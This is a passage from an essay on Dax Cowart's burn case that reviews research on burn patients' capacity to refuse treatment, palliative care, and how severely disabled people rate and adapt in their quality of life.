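In the 1970s, the staff at a Los Angeles burn centre took the opposite view of early decisions. Sharon Imbus, a nurse, and Bruce Zawacki, a physician, described their practice in *Autonomy for Burned Patients When Survival Is Unprecedented* (1977). Some patients arrived with burns so severe that the staff knew of no one who had survived similar injuries. Such patients are often lucid for the first few hours. The staff told them the truth about their chances and asked whether they wanted full treatment or ordinary care, which would keep them comfortable. Of 24 such patients, 21 chose ordinary care and three chose full treatment.

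These results are evidence against the claim that a burn patient can't contribute to early decisions. If Imbus and Zawacki were right that their patients were lucid, some severely burned people can understand a grave choice within hours of the injury, and they do not all choose alike. A skeptic could say that the patients were in shock and said what the staff seemed to want to hear. That could explain why nearly all of them made the same choice, but so could their understanding that they were almost certainly dying.

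The Los Angeles patients faced a much simpler choice than Cowart's. They had to decide how to spend what would probably be their last hours or days, and they didn't have to imagine ten years of blindness. Cowart's doctors expected him to live if they treated him, so he had to compare months of pain with a life he had never experienced. The Los Angeles study is good evidence that some patients have the capacity to make the easier decision soon after injury, but it provides little evidence about whether they could have foreseen life after a survivable burn.

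Fewer patients now face the choice that Imbus and Zawacki offered, because people survive worse burns. Doctors often estimate the danger with the revised Baux score, which adds the patient's age to the percentage of the body burned, plus 17 if the patient has also inhaled smoke. Cowart would have scored about 90, or 107 with smoke damage to his lungs. According to *Harborview Burns*, a review of a Seattle burn centre's patients from 1974 to 2009, people aged 16 to 45 had survived scores of around 150. Doctors there still offered comfort care, which relieves suffering without trying to prolong life. Of the 84 patients who died in the centre from 2005 to 2009, 31 received it from arrival. But Cowart's burns would now be well within the range that a young patient is expected to survive, and such a patient's refusal of treatment would raise the same problem as Cowart's did in 1973.

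### Refusal, pain and palliative care today

Doctors now generally accept that a capable patient may refuse life-sustaining treatment, but practice in burn units varies. Parsi and Winslade repeat what a burn physician in Alabama told the philosopher Greg Pence: "They all want to die, and I just ignore them." It would be unfair to judge a whole specialty by one doctor's second-hand comment, but Hurst, Mahanes and Marshall found similar barriers to refusing treatment in *Dax's Case Redux* (2014), a case study of a man burned when alcohol flared up on a backyard cooking fire. They blamed the myths that burn patients must simply bear intense pain to recover and that a patient's decision to stop means the physician has failed. Like Burt, they wanted doctors to stay closely engaged with the patient, partly because it would help them recognize when he had truly had enough.

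Some units have made such conversations routine. *How Long Do We Have?*, a 2025 study of burn patients taken off ventilators to die, describes a hospital where burn doctors talk with patients and families on admission about the injury, the likely treatment and the expected complications. They repeat the formal discussion every week if the patient is critically ill or has burns over more than 20 per cent of the body. On this schedule, Cowart would have had more than thirty formal discussions before he left Parkland.

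Patients more often refuse single treatments, and Goff and colleagues point out that the effects of these refusals add up. Missing one therapy session may do little harm, but missing a week of them can do real harm, and a patient who refuses for hours to let nurses turn him is in more danger than one who refuses once. If a patient wants to live, staff can reasonably appeal to that goal when they press him to accept the next session.

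Pain control has improved a great deal since 1973, though it is far from uniform. *Comparative Analysis of Recent Burn Guidelines Regarding Specific Aspects of Anesthesia* (Gigengack, Slob and colleagues, 2025) compares recent recommendations from burn societies and other medical bodies. For acute pain, these bodies recommend combining an opioid with other painkillers, and several add ketamine or sedatives for painful procedures. Most also recommend methods such as hypnosis, music or virtual reality. But they don't specify which opioid suits burn patients best, and they have no common strategy for sedation during procedures. EAST, an American association of trauma surgeons, set out a plan for a new guideline in *Sedation and Pain Management in the Burn Patient* (2025) because, it said, there was no consensus guideline for the complex pain that follows a major burn. The relief that might have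 persuaded Cowart is more widely available now, but how much a patient gets may still depend on the hospital.

Palliative care specialists could help with both the pain and the decision. They treat symptoms and talk with patients about what they want from treatment, and they can do so while the burn team is still trying to save the patient's life. Sayers, Embree and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of a Palliative Care Assessment Tool*, put the share of burn patients who see one at only 2 per cent. Lamphier, Nosanov and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a Palliative Consultation Process at an Urban Burn Center*, describe a large unit that introduced consultation criteria in 2023 because its doctors had seldom asked for this help.

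The criteria can still miss a patient like Cowart. *Embedding Palliative Care Triggers in Burn ICU Practice* (Friedl, Trainor and colleagues, 2026) describes a Wisconsin unit that added a prompt for palliative consultation to its admission paperwork, meant for patients with a revised Baux score above 80 and serious existing illnesses. Cowart's score would have been high enough, but he was a healthy 25-year-old, so the prompt probably would not have applied to him. He would then have seen a palliative specialist only if someone on the ward had treated his refusal as a reason to call one.

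## How good do severely disabled people say their lives are?

A doctor who wanted to correct Cowart's picture of his future would have needed to know how people with comparable injuries judge their own lives. When researchers ask people with many kinds of severe disability, a large share, often more than half, call their lives good. Outsiders expect something much closer to misery. This gap is called the disability paradox, a phrase later writers usually credit to Albrecht and Devlieger's *The disability paradox* (1999).

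Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people about a set list of topics and let them answer in their own words. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent said their quality of life was good or excellent. The rest rated it lower, and some called it poor. If a doctor had given these figures to Cowart, Cowart could fairly have asked which group he was likely to be in.

Albrecht and Devlieger thought disabled people rated their lives highly if they had found a balance between body, mind and spirit and had kept up harmonious relationships with the people and the world around them. The first part is hard to test, because feeling that body, mind and spirit are in balance is nearly the same as feeling that life is going well. The part about relationships is easier to test, and later surveys give it mixed support.

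### What medical staff expect

Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues (1994), in *Quality of life following spinal cord injury*, asked emergency nurses, technicians and doctors at three major trauma centres to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. The researchers compared the 153 replies with answers that 128 survivors of injuries high on the spine had given in earlier research. Only 18 per cent of the staff thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92 per cent of the survivors were. Only 17 per cent of the staff expected an average or better quality of life, but 86 per cent of the survivors reported one.

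The comparison has some survivorship bias, because it includes only people who lived long enough to answer questions. But this could hardly explain the whole gap. To bring 92 per cent down to 18, there would have to be about four people left out, all sorry to be alive, for every survivor who answered.

The staff's expectations affected the treatment they would want for themselves. If they were injured this badly, 22 per cent would want nothing done to keep them alive, and another 23 per cent only pain relief. Gerhart and Corbet add that 22 per cent would want every intervention they needed to survive. Almost half of these professionals, who worked in the part of medicine that first receives patients like Cowart, would have wanted roughly what he asked for.

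Physicians in general are also pessimistic. In *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (2021), Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues asked 714 practising American physicians how the overall quality of life of people with significant disability compares with that of people without disability. The response rate was 61 per cent, and 82.4 per cent of those who replied thought it was worse. Personal experience seemed to make little difference. The figure was 84 per cent among physicians who had a significant disability or a family member with one, and 82 per cent among the rest.

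The 82.4 per cent figure includes physicians who answered "a little worse" as well as those who answered "a lot worse", and those who answered "a little worse" may have been right. Stahl (2025), in *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care*, contrasts the figure with research that she says shows even people with severe disabilities rate their quality of life about as highly as non-disabled people do. That claim is too strong, at least for spinal cord injury. Weckwerth, Gaschler and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Trapped and Optimistic*, cite work by Lucas in which the average person in the comparison group was more satisfied with life than about 78 per cent of people with spinal cord injuries.

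Recent national figures are also modest. *The quality of life experienced by persons with spinal cord injury in Finland* (Eskola, Tallqvist and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 879 people, about half of those eligible for a nationwide survey. On a scale where 2 meant fair, 3 good and 5 excellent, the average was 2.6. In *Identification and relationship of quality of life and self-care ability*, a study of 392 Chinese patients, 51 per cent had scores in the moderate range, 46 per cent in the good range and only 1 per cent in the excellent range. Most of these people were neither miserable nor thriving. Most of the emergency staff did not expect to be glad to be alive at all after such an injury, a mistake that the physicians in the later survey may not have made.

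In the Finnish survey, the severity of a spinal injury did not independently predict how people rated their lives once Eskola and colleagues allowed for other characteristics. Poor general health, badly managed complications and inadequate services were associated with lower ratings, while close social support and self-esteem were associated with higher ones. Cowart had predicted the quality of his future life from the extent of his physical losses. If the Finnish result holds for other injuries, that inference is weak, and a doctor would have needed to ask about his sleep, his pain and who would help him at home to make a better forecast.

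Low expectations can harm patients who want to live. Stahl describes Michael Hickson, a blind and quadriplegic man with a brain injury who caught Covid-19 in 2020 and died after his doctors decided against putting him on a ventilator. His wife recorded a conversation in which a doctor said her husband did not have much quality of life and confirmed that he meant the paralysis and the brain injury. The hospital could not comment, and nobody knows whether a ventilator would have saved him. Stahl warns against concluding that doctors should prolong every life. A disabled person may think that doctors undervalue lives like his and still refuse aggressive treatment, and Cowart's later views fit that description well.

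### Patients who can barely move or speak

Locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a brainstem stroke, leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. People with the classic form communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Many healthy people would probably guess that such a life is unbearable.

For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association. Respondents rated their well-being on a scale from −5, the worst period they had ever known, to +5, the best period of their lives before the stroke. Of the 65 people in the analysis, 47 (72 per cent) rated theirs at zero or more, which Bruno and colleagues counted as happy. Their median was +3, while the other 18 had a median of −4. Because most ratings were well above or well below zero, an average of the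 two groups would describe hardly anyone.

These results may not apply to all locked-in patients. Only 91 of the 168 members replied, and Bruno and colleagues excluded 26 of those because their answers were incomplete. The true share of happy members could be anywhere from 28 per cent, if all 103 missing people were unhappy, to 89 per cent, if they were all happy. It is probably somewhat below 72 per cent, because respondents who left out the well-being questions had more pain than those who answered them, and very unhappy people may not have replied at all. The respondents were also better off physically than the term "locked-in" suggests, since 55 per cent had recovered some speech and 70 per cent some movement in their limbs.

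They may also have said what others expected of them. The questionnaire was anonymous, but most patients needed a helper to fill it in, and it is awkward to tell the person who feeds and washes you that you are miserable. Bruno and colleagues had asked helpers in writing not to influence the answers. People who know that doctors may give up on them also have a reason to describe their lives as good, while those applying for benefits or more care have a reason to emphasise the difficulties. Some locked-in respondents chose ratings near the bottom of the scale, which neither motive explains.

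The happy and unhappy groups did not differ in income, religion or whether they lived at home, and there was no clear difference in whether they had a partner. These results do not fit well with Albrecht and Devlieger's emphasis on relationships. Unhappiness was associated with anxiety, failure to recover speech and a more recent stroke. The link with time since the stroke may mean that people adapt, or that unhappy patients die sooner, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

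Only four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia, which was illegal in France, wanted it. Yet 58 per cent did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, and only about half of the happy respondents wanted resuscitation. Bruno and colleagues admit that this makes the happy ratings harder to interpret. Some respondents may have been less content than they said. Others may have enjoyed their lives but set a limit on what they would go through to prolong them, as Cowart did.

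People who have lived with locked-in syndrome for a median of eight years are in a very different situation from a patient in his first weeks on a ward. In 2020, Weckwerth and colleagues studied a group closer to that patient's situation, 75 people on ventilators in a German hospital. Of these, 46 had spinal cord injuries and 29 had other serious conditions such as heart failure. None could speak, so they answered by looking at choices on a screen that tracked their eyes. Only two eligible patients refused, so volunteer bias is much less of a worry than in the French survey.

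The two groups gave similar answers overall, and both felt trapped and insecure. On a scale from −2 to +2, the patients with spinal cord injuries felt more trapped (−1.54 against −1.10) and less optimistic (−0.11 against 0.45). They were not significantly more likely to fear things like needing constant help or losing a partner. Weckwerth and colleagues conclude that what patients were going through at the time affected their answers more than the prospect of permanent disability. The study was small and could have missed a moderate difference, and the spinal cord patients scored slightly worse on the overall measure. But the conclusion fits Cowart's statement that he refused treatment more because of the pain he was in than because of the life ahead of him.

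Ratings given soon after an injury, whether good or bad, should probably be read with caution. Weckwerth and colleagues cite a study in which 87 per cent of people with spinal cord injuries still hoped for a full recovery and only a quarter agreed that their injury was likely to be permanent. Those with more hope were more satisfied with life. Some contentment after injury may therefore depend on a belief that will turn out to be false, and a doctor should not present it to a new patient as contentment with permanent disability.

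### Survivors of massive burns

The people most comparable to Cowart are others who survived burns over at least half of the body. *Physical and Mental Health Recovery After Large Burn Injuries* (Grobowski, Morumganti and colleagues, 2026) used questionnaires from 1,113 American adults at intervals up to five years after their injury. The study divided the adults into three groups, with burns over 20 to 49.9 per cent of the body, 50 to 69.9 per cent, and 70 per cent or more. Cowart, at about 65 per cent, would have been in the middle group.

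Larger burns left people with worse physical function, more pain and more trouble with their usual activities, but mental health did not differ by burn size. If Cowart thought that burns as extensive as his must cause more lasting distress than smaller ones, these results are evidence against that view.

Similar scores do not show that the survivors were doing well, because the comparison group also had serious burns and everyone could have been struggling. *Quality of Life in Burn Survivors Post-Discharge*, a 2026 review, gives some reason to think that many were. It describes high rates of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, especially early on, and pain and psychological symptoms that can last for years. Many patients never reach the quality of life normal for the general population, although some report having grown as people since the injury.

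Burn researchers also have trouble reaching former patients. Petrou, Papas and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Health-Related Quality of Life in Postburn Adult Survivors*, got answers from 70 of the 135 people admitted to a burn intensive care unit in Cyprus over about four years. Burn size is also only a rough guide to what a particular person has lost. Few people in any of these studies can have been blind, badly scarred and almost without fingers at once. A doctor could therefore have used the figures to challenge Cowart's certainty, but not to promise him a good life.

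### When a rating changes its meaning

Even an honest answer from a representative patient can mislead if the patient has changed how he uses the rating scale. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* illustrates this with a man who rates his pain at 8 out of 10 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards, an apparent improvement of three points. When he sees both scores, he decides that the 8 should have been a 6. By his present standard, he has improved by only one point, and the other two come from the change in how he uses the scale.

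A change in what the ratings mean could also hide a loss after an injury. Suppose a pilot rates his life at 8 before an accident and 7 several years later, so he appears to have lost very little. If a 10 used to mean flying whenever he liked and now means a day without pain among friends, he may say on reflection that his old life deserved a 10, which would make his loss three points by his present standard.

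Psychologists use the term "response shift" for such a change in what a rating means. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Howard and colleagues coined the term in 1979 after they ran a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard proposed that they had come to judge their own dogmatism more strictly. To test this, he had people rate their earlier selves again by their new standard. Researchers still use this method, called the then-test, and the man with the pain scores was in effect taking one.

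Response shift covers three kinds of change. People may change the standard they use to rate their lives (recalibration), give different weights to the parts of their lives (reprioritization), or revise their idea of what a good life is (reconceptualization). In *Response shifting*, a 2026 synthesis of 14 studies that used interviews and similar methods, patients who had recalibrated compared themselves with their own worse days or with people in poorer health.

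Only recalibration is clearly a measurement problem. If the pilot still longs to fly but leaves that out of his rating because he knows he never will, he is less happy than his 7 suggests. If he has come to care more about his friends and his new work, his life may really have become better for him, though it is a separate question whether contentment reached this way should carry full moral weight. Cowart gave up flying and found that trial work came closest to it, which sounds more like he changed his priorities than lowered his standards.

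In *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 150 studies that looked for response shift and found that 130 had detected it at least once. But many studies ran dozens of tests, and only 16.3 per cent of the 4,868 individual tests were positive. The effects were mostly small. For recalibration, the median effect was typically between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). For changes in priorities or in the idea of a good life, the median was rarely above 0.15.

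In a follow-up, Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues (2024) put the average effect at 0.30. The then-test detected response shift about 30 per cent of the time, while statistical models of how answers relate to one another detected it 14 per cent of the time. The then-test relies on memory, which may account for some of the difference. Bruno and colleagues mention evidence that paraplegic people remember their past as happier than others do. Someone with such a memory would rate his old life higher and seem to have changed his standard when he had only misremembered. Sawatzky and colleagues treated every effect as positive, so their average can't show whether patients tend to overrate or underrate their lives.

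A shift of this size is too small to explain the widest gaps between patients and outsiders. If gladness to be alive followed a bell curve, the emergency staff's 18 per cent and the survivors' 92 per cent would be more than two standard deviations apart. The comparison is rough because most research on response shift concerns illness and treatment, and a catastrophic injury may change people's standards more. Still, if recalibration raises disabled people's ratings of their lives by a third of a standard deviation, the real difference between their lives and other people's is larger than the surveys suggest.

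Two research teams tried to address this problem directly. In *Are they really that happy?*, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008) tested for recalibration in people with lung disease or diabetes and ruled it out as an explanation of their ratings. That is encouraging, but these patients had not suddenly lost their sight or the use of their limbs. Bruno and colleagues chose a scale based on each person's own best and worst times so that respondents would not compare themselves with other locked-in patients. A rating of +3 on that scale is harder to dismiss as meaning only "good for someone in my condition". If respondents idealised their lives before the stroke, the rating may even understate how well they were doing.

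### Is there a paradox at all?

Some critics accept the ratings but object to the word "paradox". A 2000 commentary on Albrecht and Devlieger was titled *The illusion of paradox*, and Bruno and colleagues summarise this position as taking disabled people's answers at face value. On this view, disabled people's good ratings of their lives are puzzling only to someone who already assumes that disability makes a life bad. Iezzoni and colleagues likewise call the concept "somewhat outdated", because it makes people without disabilities the authorities on what a good life is.

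The objection draws on the social model of disability. Houtz and Mueller (2025), in *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education*, explain that its supporters distinguish an impairment, such as deafness, from the disadvantages people create by building and organising the world for those who can hear. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues for a related view, that disability is a "mere difference" that doesn't make a life worse on its own, although prejudice and physical barriers often do. The Blog of the APA's *How Disability Affects Well-being* (2025) contrasts her view with that of Peter Singer, who has held that disabled people's lives are typically worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being*, most mainstream philosophers now take a more nuanced position, and some claims that disability is neutral are less radical than they appear.

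Campbell, Nyholm and Walter (2021), in *Disability and the Goods of Life*, tried to dissolve the paradox by asking whether disabled people lack the things that usually make a life go well. They considered happiness, rewarding relationships, knowledge and achievement, and found that people with sensory, mobility, intellectual or social disabilities can, for the most part, have them. A reply, *Disability and Achievement*, argues that Campbell and his colleagues would trivialise achievement by measuring its size by the effort it takes, but agrees that many disabilities leave achievement within reach. Cowart had expected to sell pencils and became a trial lawyer, so his case supports both sides.

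The critics are right that disabled people should not have to explain why they are content. But emergency staff's predictions about life after spinal cord injury differed from what survivors reported, and the reason outsiders predict so badly would need explaining even if disability were entirely neutral. Cowart made the same kind of prediction when he was newly disabled himself.

A person can have a good life with a disability and still be harmed by the impairment. Houtz and Mueller acknowledge that pain and severe fatigue are bad in ways that better buildings and attitudes can't fully remove. In *Ways to Be Worse Off*, Stoner suggests that people can be worse off in two ways, one typified by hassles and the other by loneliness, and that disability usually brings only the first. Later in life, Cowart needed help getting ready each morning, but he also had a wife, friends and work he loved.

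## How far do people adapt, and how long does it take?

A single survey can show how disabled people rate their lives now, but not how far their well-being fell after the injury or how much of it came back. For many years the best-known evidence on recovery was *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), in which Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 29 people paralysed in accidents with 22 major lottery winners and 22 people who had experienced neither. On average, the lottery winners rated their happiness at 4.00 out of 5, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. Psychologists took these results as support for the "hedonic treadmill", a theory Brickman had helped propose in 1971, which holds that people return to a neutral level of happiness whatever happens to them.

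The results became famous in a distorted form. In a 2004 talk watched online by millions, the psychologist Dan Gilbert said that lottery winners and paraplegics were equally happy a year after the event. Collins (2018), in *How happy is a paraplegic a year after losing the use of their legs?*, points out that Gilbert's slide put both groups at 50 on a scale reaching 70, though Brickman and his colleagues had used a different scale. Gilbert later corrected the claim but still described the accident victims as only slightly less happy than the others.

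"Slightly" understates the gap of 0.86 points, because most people use only part of a scale like this. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, calculated that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations below the comparison group, which most psychologists would call a large difference. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, add that the gap was statistically significant even in such a tiny sample. The 78 per cent figure for spinal cord injuries that Weckwerth and colleagues cite comes from these same 29 patients. So few patients would be weak evidence on their own, but Diener and colleagues cite several later reviews that also found moderate to large gaps.

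The accident victims rated their happiness above the middle of the scale, which is higher than most people would have expected. This is evidence that other people predict victims' happiness poorly, but we can't tell from it how far the victims had adapted, because nobody had measured their happiness before their accidents or followed them afterwards.

### Following people from before the disability

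Panel studies provide better evidence because researchers interview the same people every year, whatever happens to them. When some of those people become disabled, researchers can compare their ratings from before and after. The earlier ratings matter because people who become disabled often differ from other people beforehand. In the British panel that Oswald and Powdthavee used, people who were about to become disabled rated their satisfaction with life at about 4.8 out of 7, while people without disabilities averaged 5.3. Researchers who surveyed people only afterwards would have attributed that half-point gap to the disability. Some of it may reflect failing health, since many disabilities come on gradually, but some probably reflects existing poverty and other disadvantages.

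In a 2007 study, the psychologist Richard Lucas used two national panels to compare people's happiness before and after the start of a long-term disability. Their happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little over the following years. The German panel had almost 40,000 members, of whom 679 became disabled, and Lucas had their ratings for an average of 7.18 years before the disability began and 7.39 years after. The British panel had about 27,000 members, of whom 272 became disabled, with averages of 3.48 years before and 5.31 after.

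Life satisfaction fell most among severely disabled people. According to Diener and colleagues, Germans certified as 100 per cent disabled were 1.20 standard deviations below their own earlier level, or roughly two points on the German panel's scale from 0 to 10. The panel's average rating was about 7, so a typical person who lost two points would still be at the middle of the scale. This helps to reconcile Lucas's findings with the surveys in which many disabled people call their lives good.

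In a review the same year, *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, Lucas accepted that some adaptation occurs but argued that disability, like divorce and unemployment, is associated with lasting changes in well-being. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, write that it is now widely accepted that most people's happiness is stable but that significant and lasting changes do occur.

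### How much of the loss comes back

Oswald and Powdthavee also studied the British panel and were more hopeful. They estimated that people regain between 30 and 50 per cent of the satisfaction they lose, depending on how severe the disability is. Suppose a woman rates her life at 5.0 before she becomes disabled and 4.0 just afterwards. With 40 per cent adaptation, she regains 0.4 points and rates her life at 4.4, still 0.6 below where she started.

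Oswald and Powdthavee counted people as disabled only if they were unable to work. They called the disability moderate if the person could still do housework, climb stairs, dress and walk for ten minutes, and severe if the person was unable to do one or more of these. In the raw data, 61 people became disabled and remained so for the next two years. Their average satisfaction fell from about 4.8 to 3.7 in the year the disability began. Two years later it had risen to 4.1, a recovery of a little over a third of the loss, but with so few people, chance could easily explain the rise. The ten who had become disabled through an accident, as Cowart did, lost nearly two points and regained slightly more than half of that, but ten people are too few to establish much.

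The estimate of 30 to 50 per cent comes from statistical models that used data on nearly 17,000 people, most of whom never became disabled. The table gives the estimated loss on the seven-point scale.

| Model | Disability | Loss at first | Loss after three years | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random effects | Moderate | 0.63 | 0.77 | None |
| Random effects | Severe | 0.96 | 1.06 | None |
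| Fixed effects | Moderate | 0.41 | 0.20 | About half |
| Fixed effects | Severe | 0.60 | 0.41 | About a third |
| Fixed effects, only people interviewed every year | Moderate | 0.35 | 0.04 | About 90% |
| Fixed effects, only people interviewed every year | Severe | 0.64 | 0.23 | About 64% |

A fixed-effects model compares each person only with the same person in other years, while a random-effects model also uses differences between people. The random-effects model can mislead if people with long disabilities were less satisfied all along. Their low ratings then look like harm that built up over years of disability, which can hide a real recovery. Oswald and Powdthavee think this probably explains why they disagree with Lucas, whose method was closer to random effects.

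Their explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Lucas also compared people with their own earlier ratings, so long-standing differences between people should not have distorted his results so much. Oswald and Powdthavee still found adaptation when they tried a model like Lucas's, and they admit they could not resolve all the differences. The two analyses also covered different people and periods. Lucas selected people who stayed disabled and followed them for longer. Oswald and Powdthavee's main model looked back only three years and drew partly on people who moved in and out of disability.

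Response shift may also make adaptation look greater than it is. Oswald and Powdthavee reply that long-disabled people still give lower ratings than others, which rules out complete rescaling of their answers but not partial rescaling. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data for Welfare Analysis* tested for this using plots of people's satisfaction over ten years. Of 1,127 people whose plots showed noticeable change, only 147 seemed to end up close to where they began. Few of those changes were as large as a catastrophic injury would cause, so the result is only a general warning about claims of full recovery.

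### Disabilities that end and disabilities that last

An average can also combine people whose disabilities take very different courses. *The dynamic effect of disability on work and subjective well-being* (Jones, Mavromaras and colleagues, 2018) followed working-age Australians from 2001 to 2013. Of the 2,191 who developed a disability that limited their work, 30 per cent reported it in only one year, and 28 per cent reported it once or twice more after that. The rest reported it at least three more times, and 23 per cent of the whole group had a disability this persistent that was also severe.

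Satisfaction recovered quickly and completely among people who reported a disability only once. Those with persistent, severe disabilities showed little sign of recovery even after ten years. Averaging the two groups would make it look as if people had partially adapted, although neither group had.

Jones and colleagues also review earlier panel studies with less gloomy results. Powdthavee found in 2009 that British people adapted fully to mild disability within three years but had not fully adapted to severe disability after four, including in their satisfaction with health and income. Pagán-Rodríguez found that German men fully regained their overall satisfaction but not their satisfaction with their health. His result is hard to compare with the others because his definition of disability depended partly on how satisfied people were with their health.

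The newest panel evidence supports the distinction between short and lasting disability. In *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025) studied more than 3,500 older Europeans who had no difficulty with basic daily activities, such as washing and dressing, and then developed difficulty with at least one. People with short-term disabilities returned on average to their earlier well-being, while those with long-term disabilities declined sharply and adapted much less. When the disability began, life satisfaction fell by 0.11 standard deviations, while a measure of depression worsened by 0.27. Panel research that relies on life satisfaction alone may therefore miss some of the harm. But developing difficulty with as little as one daily activity in old age is a far smaller change than Cowart's, which may be why these effects are much smaller than those Lucas found.

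In another Australian analysis, *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, Hashmi, Keating and colleagues (2024) looked for common paths instead of a single average. They followed for up to ten years 3,724 people who reported a disability in 2011. Quality of life was high throughout for about 33 per cent and low throughout for 36.5 per cent. Another 18.9 per cent started at a moderate level and improved, while 11.6 per cent got worse.

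These groups are better evidence that disabled people follow very different paths than of how often they adapt. Many of the people had been disabled long before 2011, so the first score doesn't measure life just after an injury. The measure includes physical functioning and pain, so a person with a severe impairment scores lower almost by definition. Some people in the high group also stopped being disabled. About a third of the members of that group who reported one condition in a given year reported none the next year.

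### What goes with a better recovery

Satisfaction also varies widely among people with severe disabilities. In Oswald and Powdthavee's British data, severely disabled people averaged 4.05 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.78. If their ratings followed a bell curve, about a quarter would be more satisfied than the average person without a disability, and others would be close to the bottom of the scale.

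Some of this variation comes from people's personalities before they became disabled. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* examined 307 people who became disabled over four years and had already answered questions about their personality. Agreeable people recovered faster and more completely. Diener and colleagues cite research on other hardships in which optimistic people coped better, partly because they looked for support and tried to change what was distressing them.

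Circumstances after the injury also matter, though it is often hard to tell causes from effects. The evidence on money is mixed. Oswald and Powdthavee found no clear sign that a higher income reduced the effect of disability, but they mention research on people nearing retirement in which savings did seem to reduce it. Both could be true, since savings can pay for equipment and help at home when a person's earnings have stopped. In Hashmi and colleagues' sample, richer people were less likely to be in the low group, but disability often reduces income, so some of them may have been richer because they were less disabled.

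It is also hard to tell how much having a job improves people's satisfaction with life after a disability. Jones and colleagues found that ten years after a persistent disability began, it had cut people's chance of having a job by 36 percentage points if it was severe and 11 if it was not. In *Factors associated with life satisfaction of Korean older adults with disabilities*, a 2026 survey of 536 people living alone, those with jobs scored an average of 35.6 for life satisfaction and those without scored 22.5. Healthier people find it easier to keep a job, so work can't account for the whole difference. Cowart's history suggests that wellbeing and work can each affect the other, because he could not get through law school until he slept better, and he then found a career he loved.

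The Koreans who often saw people close to them were more satisfied, and those who lacked the help they needed with daily activities were less satisfied. *Health and Well-Being of Persons of Working Age up to Seven Years after Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* followed survivors in northern Sweden. They described their families as important to their recovery, valued a meaningful everyday life, and tried not to compare it with their life before the injury. These findings fit Parsi and Winslade's account of how much Cowart's wives, friends and colleagues helped him.

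The panels provide less evidence on pain control. Hashmi and colleagues' measure counts pain as part of quality of life, so it can't show separately whether relieving pain helps people adapt. Diener and colleagues describe a theory that people adapt to a condition as it stops drawing their attention. Severe pain is very hard to ignore, so if that is right, relieving it should help people adapt. In the Finnish survey of spinal injury, badly managed complications were associated with lower ratings, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

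Mental health may be easier to improve than the injury itself. In Hashmi and colleagues' sample, psychosocial conditions were more strongly associated with persistently low quality of life than physical conditions were. But living near medical care may not be enough. *Chronic disease onset and wellbeing development*, a German panel analysis, found that easier access to healthcare did not reduce the fall in well-being when a chronic disease began.

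### From the first weeks to the seventh year

Mood can improve soon after a catastrophic injury. Diener and colleagues describe 1982 research by Silver in which people with spinal cord injuries reported strong negative emotions one week after the accident, but two months later happiness was their strongest emotion. This result concerns mood, though, and a person can enjoy much of the day and still think that life as a whole has gone badly. Some of the early happiness may also have rested on hopes of a full recovery. Two months after the explosion, Cowart was still going through the tankings, and the pain would have kept his mood low whatever he thought about his future.

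Satisfaction with life seems to change more slowly. It drops in the year the disability begins, and if Oswald and Powdthavee are right, people regain a substantial part of the loss over the next three years. For people with severe and lasting disabilities, neither Lucas nor Jones and colleagues found much recovery after that, on average, though individuals may still recover late. The Swedish survivors described adjusting for years, even though their overall health and functioning were much the same seven years after the injury as after one. *Life satisfaction 18 months and 10 years following spinal cord injury* reports that, after ten years, New Zealanders who felt considerably disabled were about 22 per cent less likely to be satisfied with their lives than those who felt less disabled or not disabled at all.

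Recovery from other losses can also be slow. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*, widowed people take about seven years to adapt mostly, but not completely, to the death of a spouse.

By Cowart's account, he too needed about seven years to begin getting back on his feet. If Oswald and Powdthavee's estimate is right, he should have regained much of his lost satisfaction by 1976 or 1977, so his recovery was slow. By Lucas's findings, his long misery was fairly typical, but his later happiness was unexpected. In either case, a doctor who had promised him in 1974 that he would soon feel better would have been wrong, and the averages gave no strong reason to expect a dramatic improvement after 1980. He never regained his sight or his fingers, but his sleep and circumstances improved, so getting used to his losses was only part of his recovery.

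Oswald and Powdthavee counted people as disabled only while they were unable to work, so some recoveries like Cowart's would not show up in their results. If he had been in their panel, he would have left the disabled group when he began practising law, although he was still blind.

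## Why do new patients and outsiders expect lasting misery?

In hospital, Cowart expected much the same misery that emergency staff expect when they imagine a spinal cord injury. Unlike outsiders, new patients like him know the pain very well, but neither group has experienced the life that follows.

Psychologists suggest that people may expect lasting misery because they think only about what an injury takes away, overlook their own ability to cope, or assume that what they feel now will last. Most of the experiments tested healthy people imagining a loss, so the results may not hold for someone who has just suffered one.

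### Thinking only about the loss

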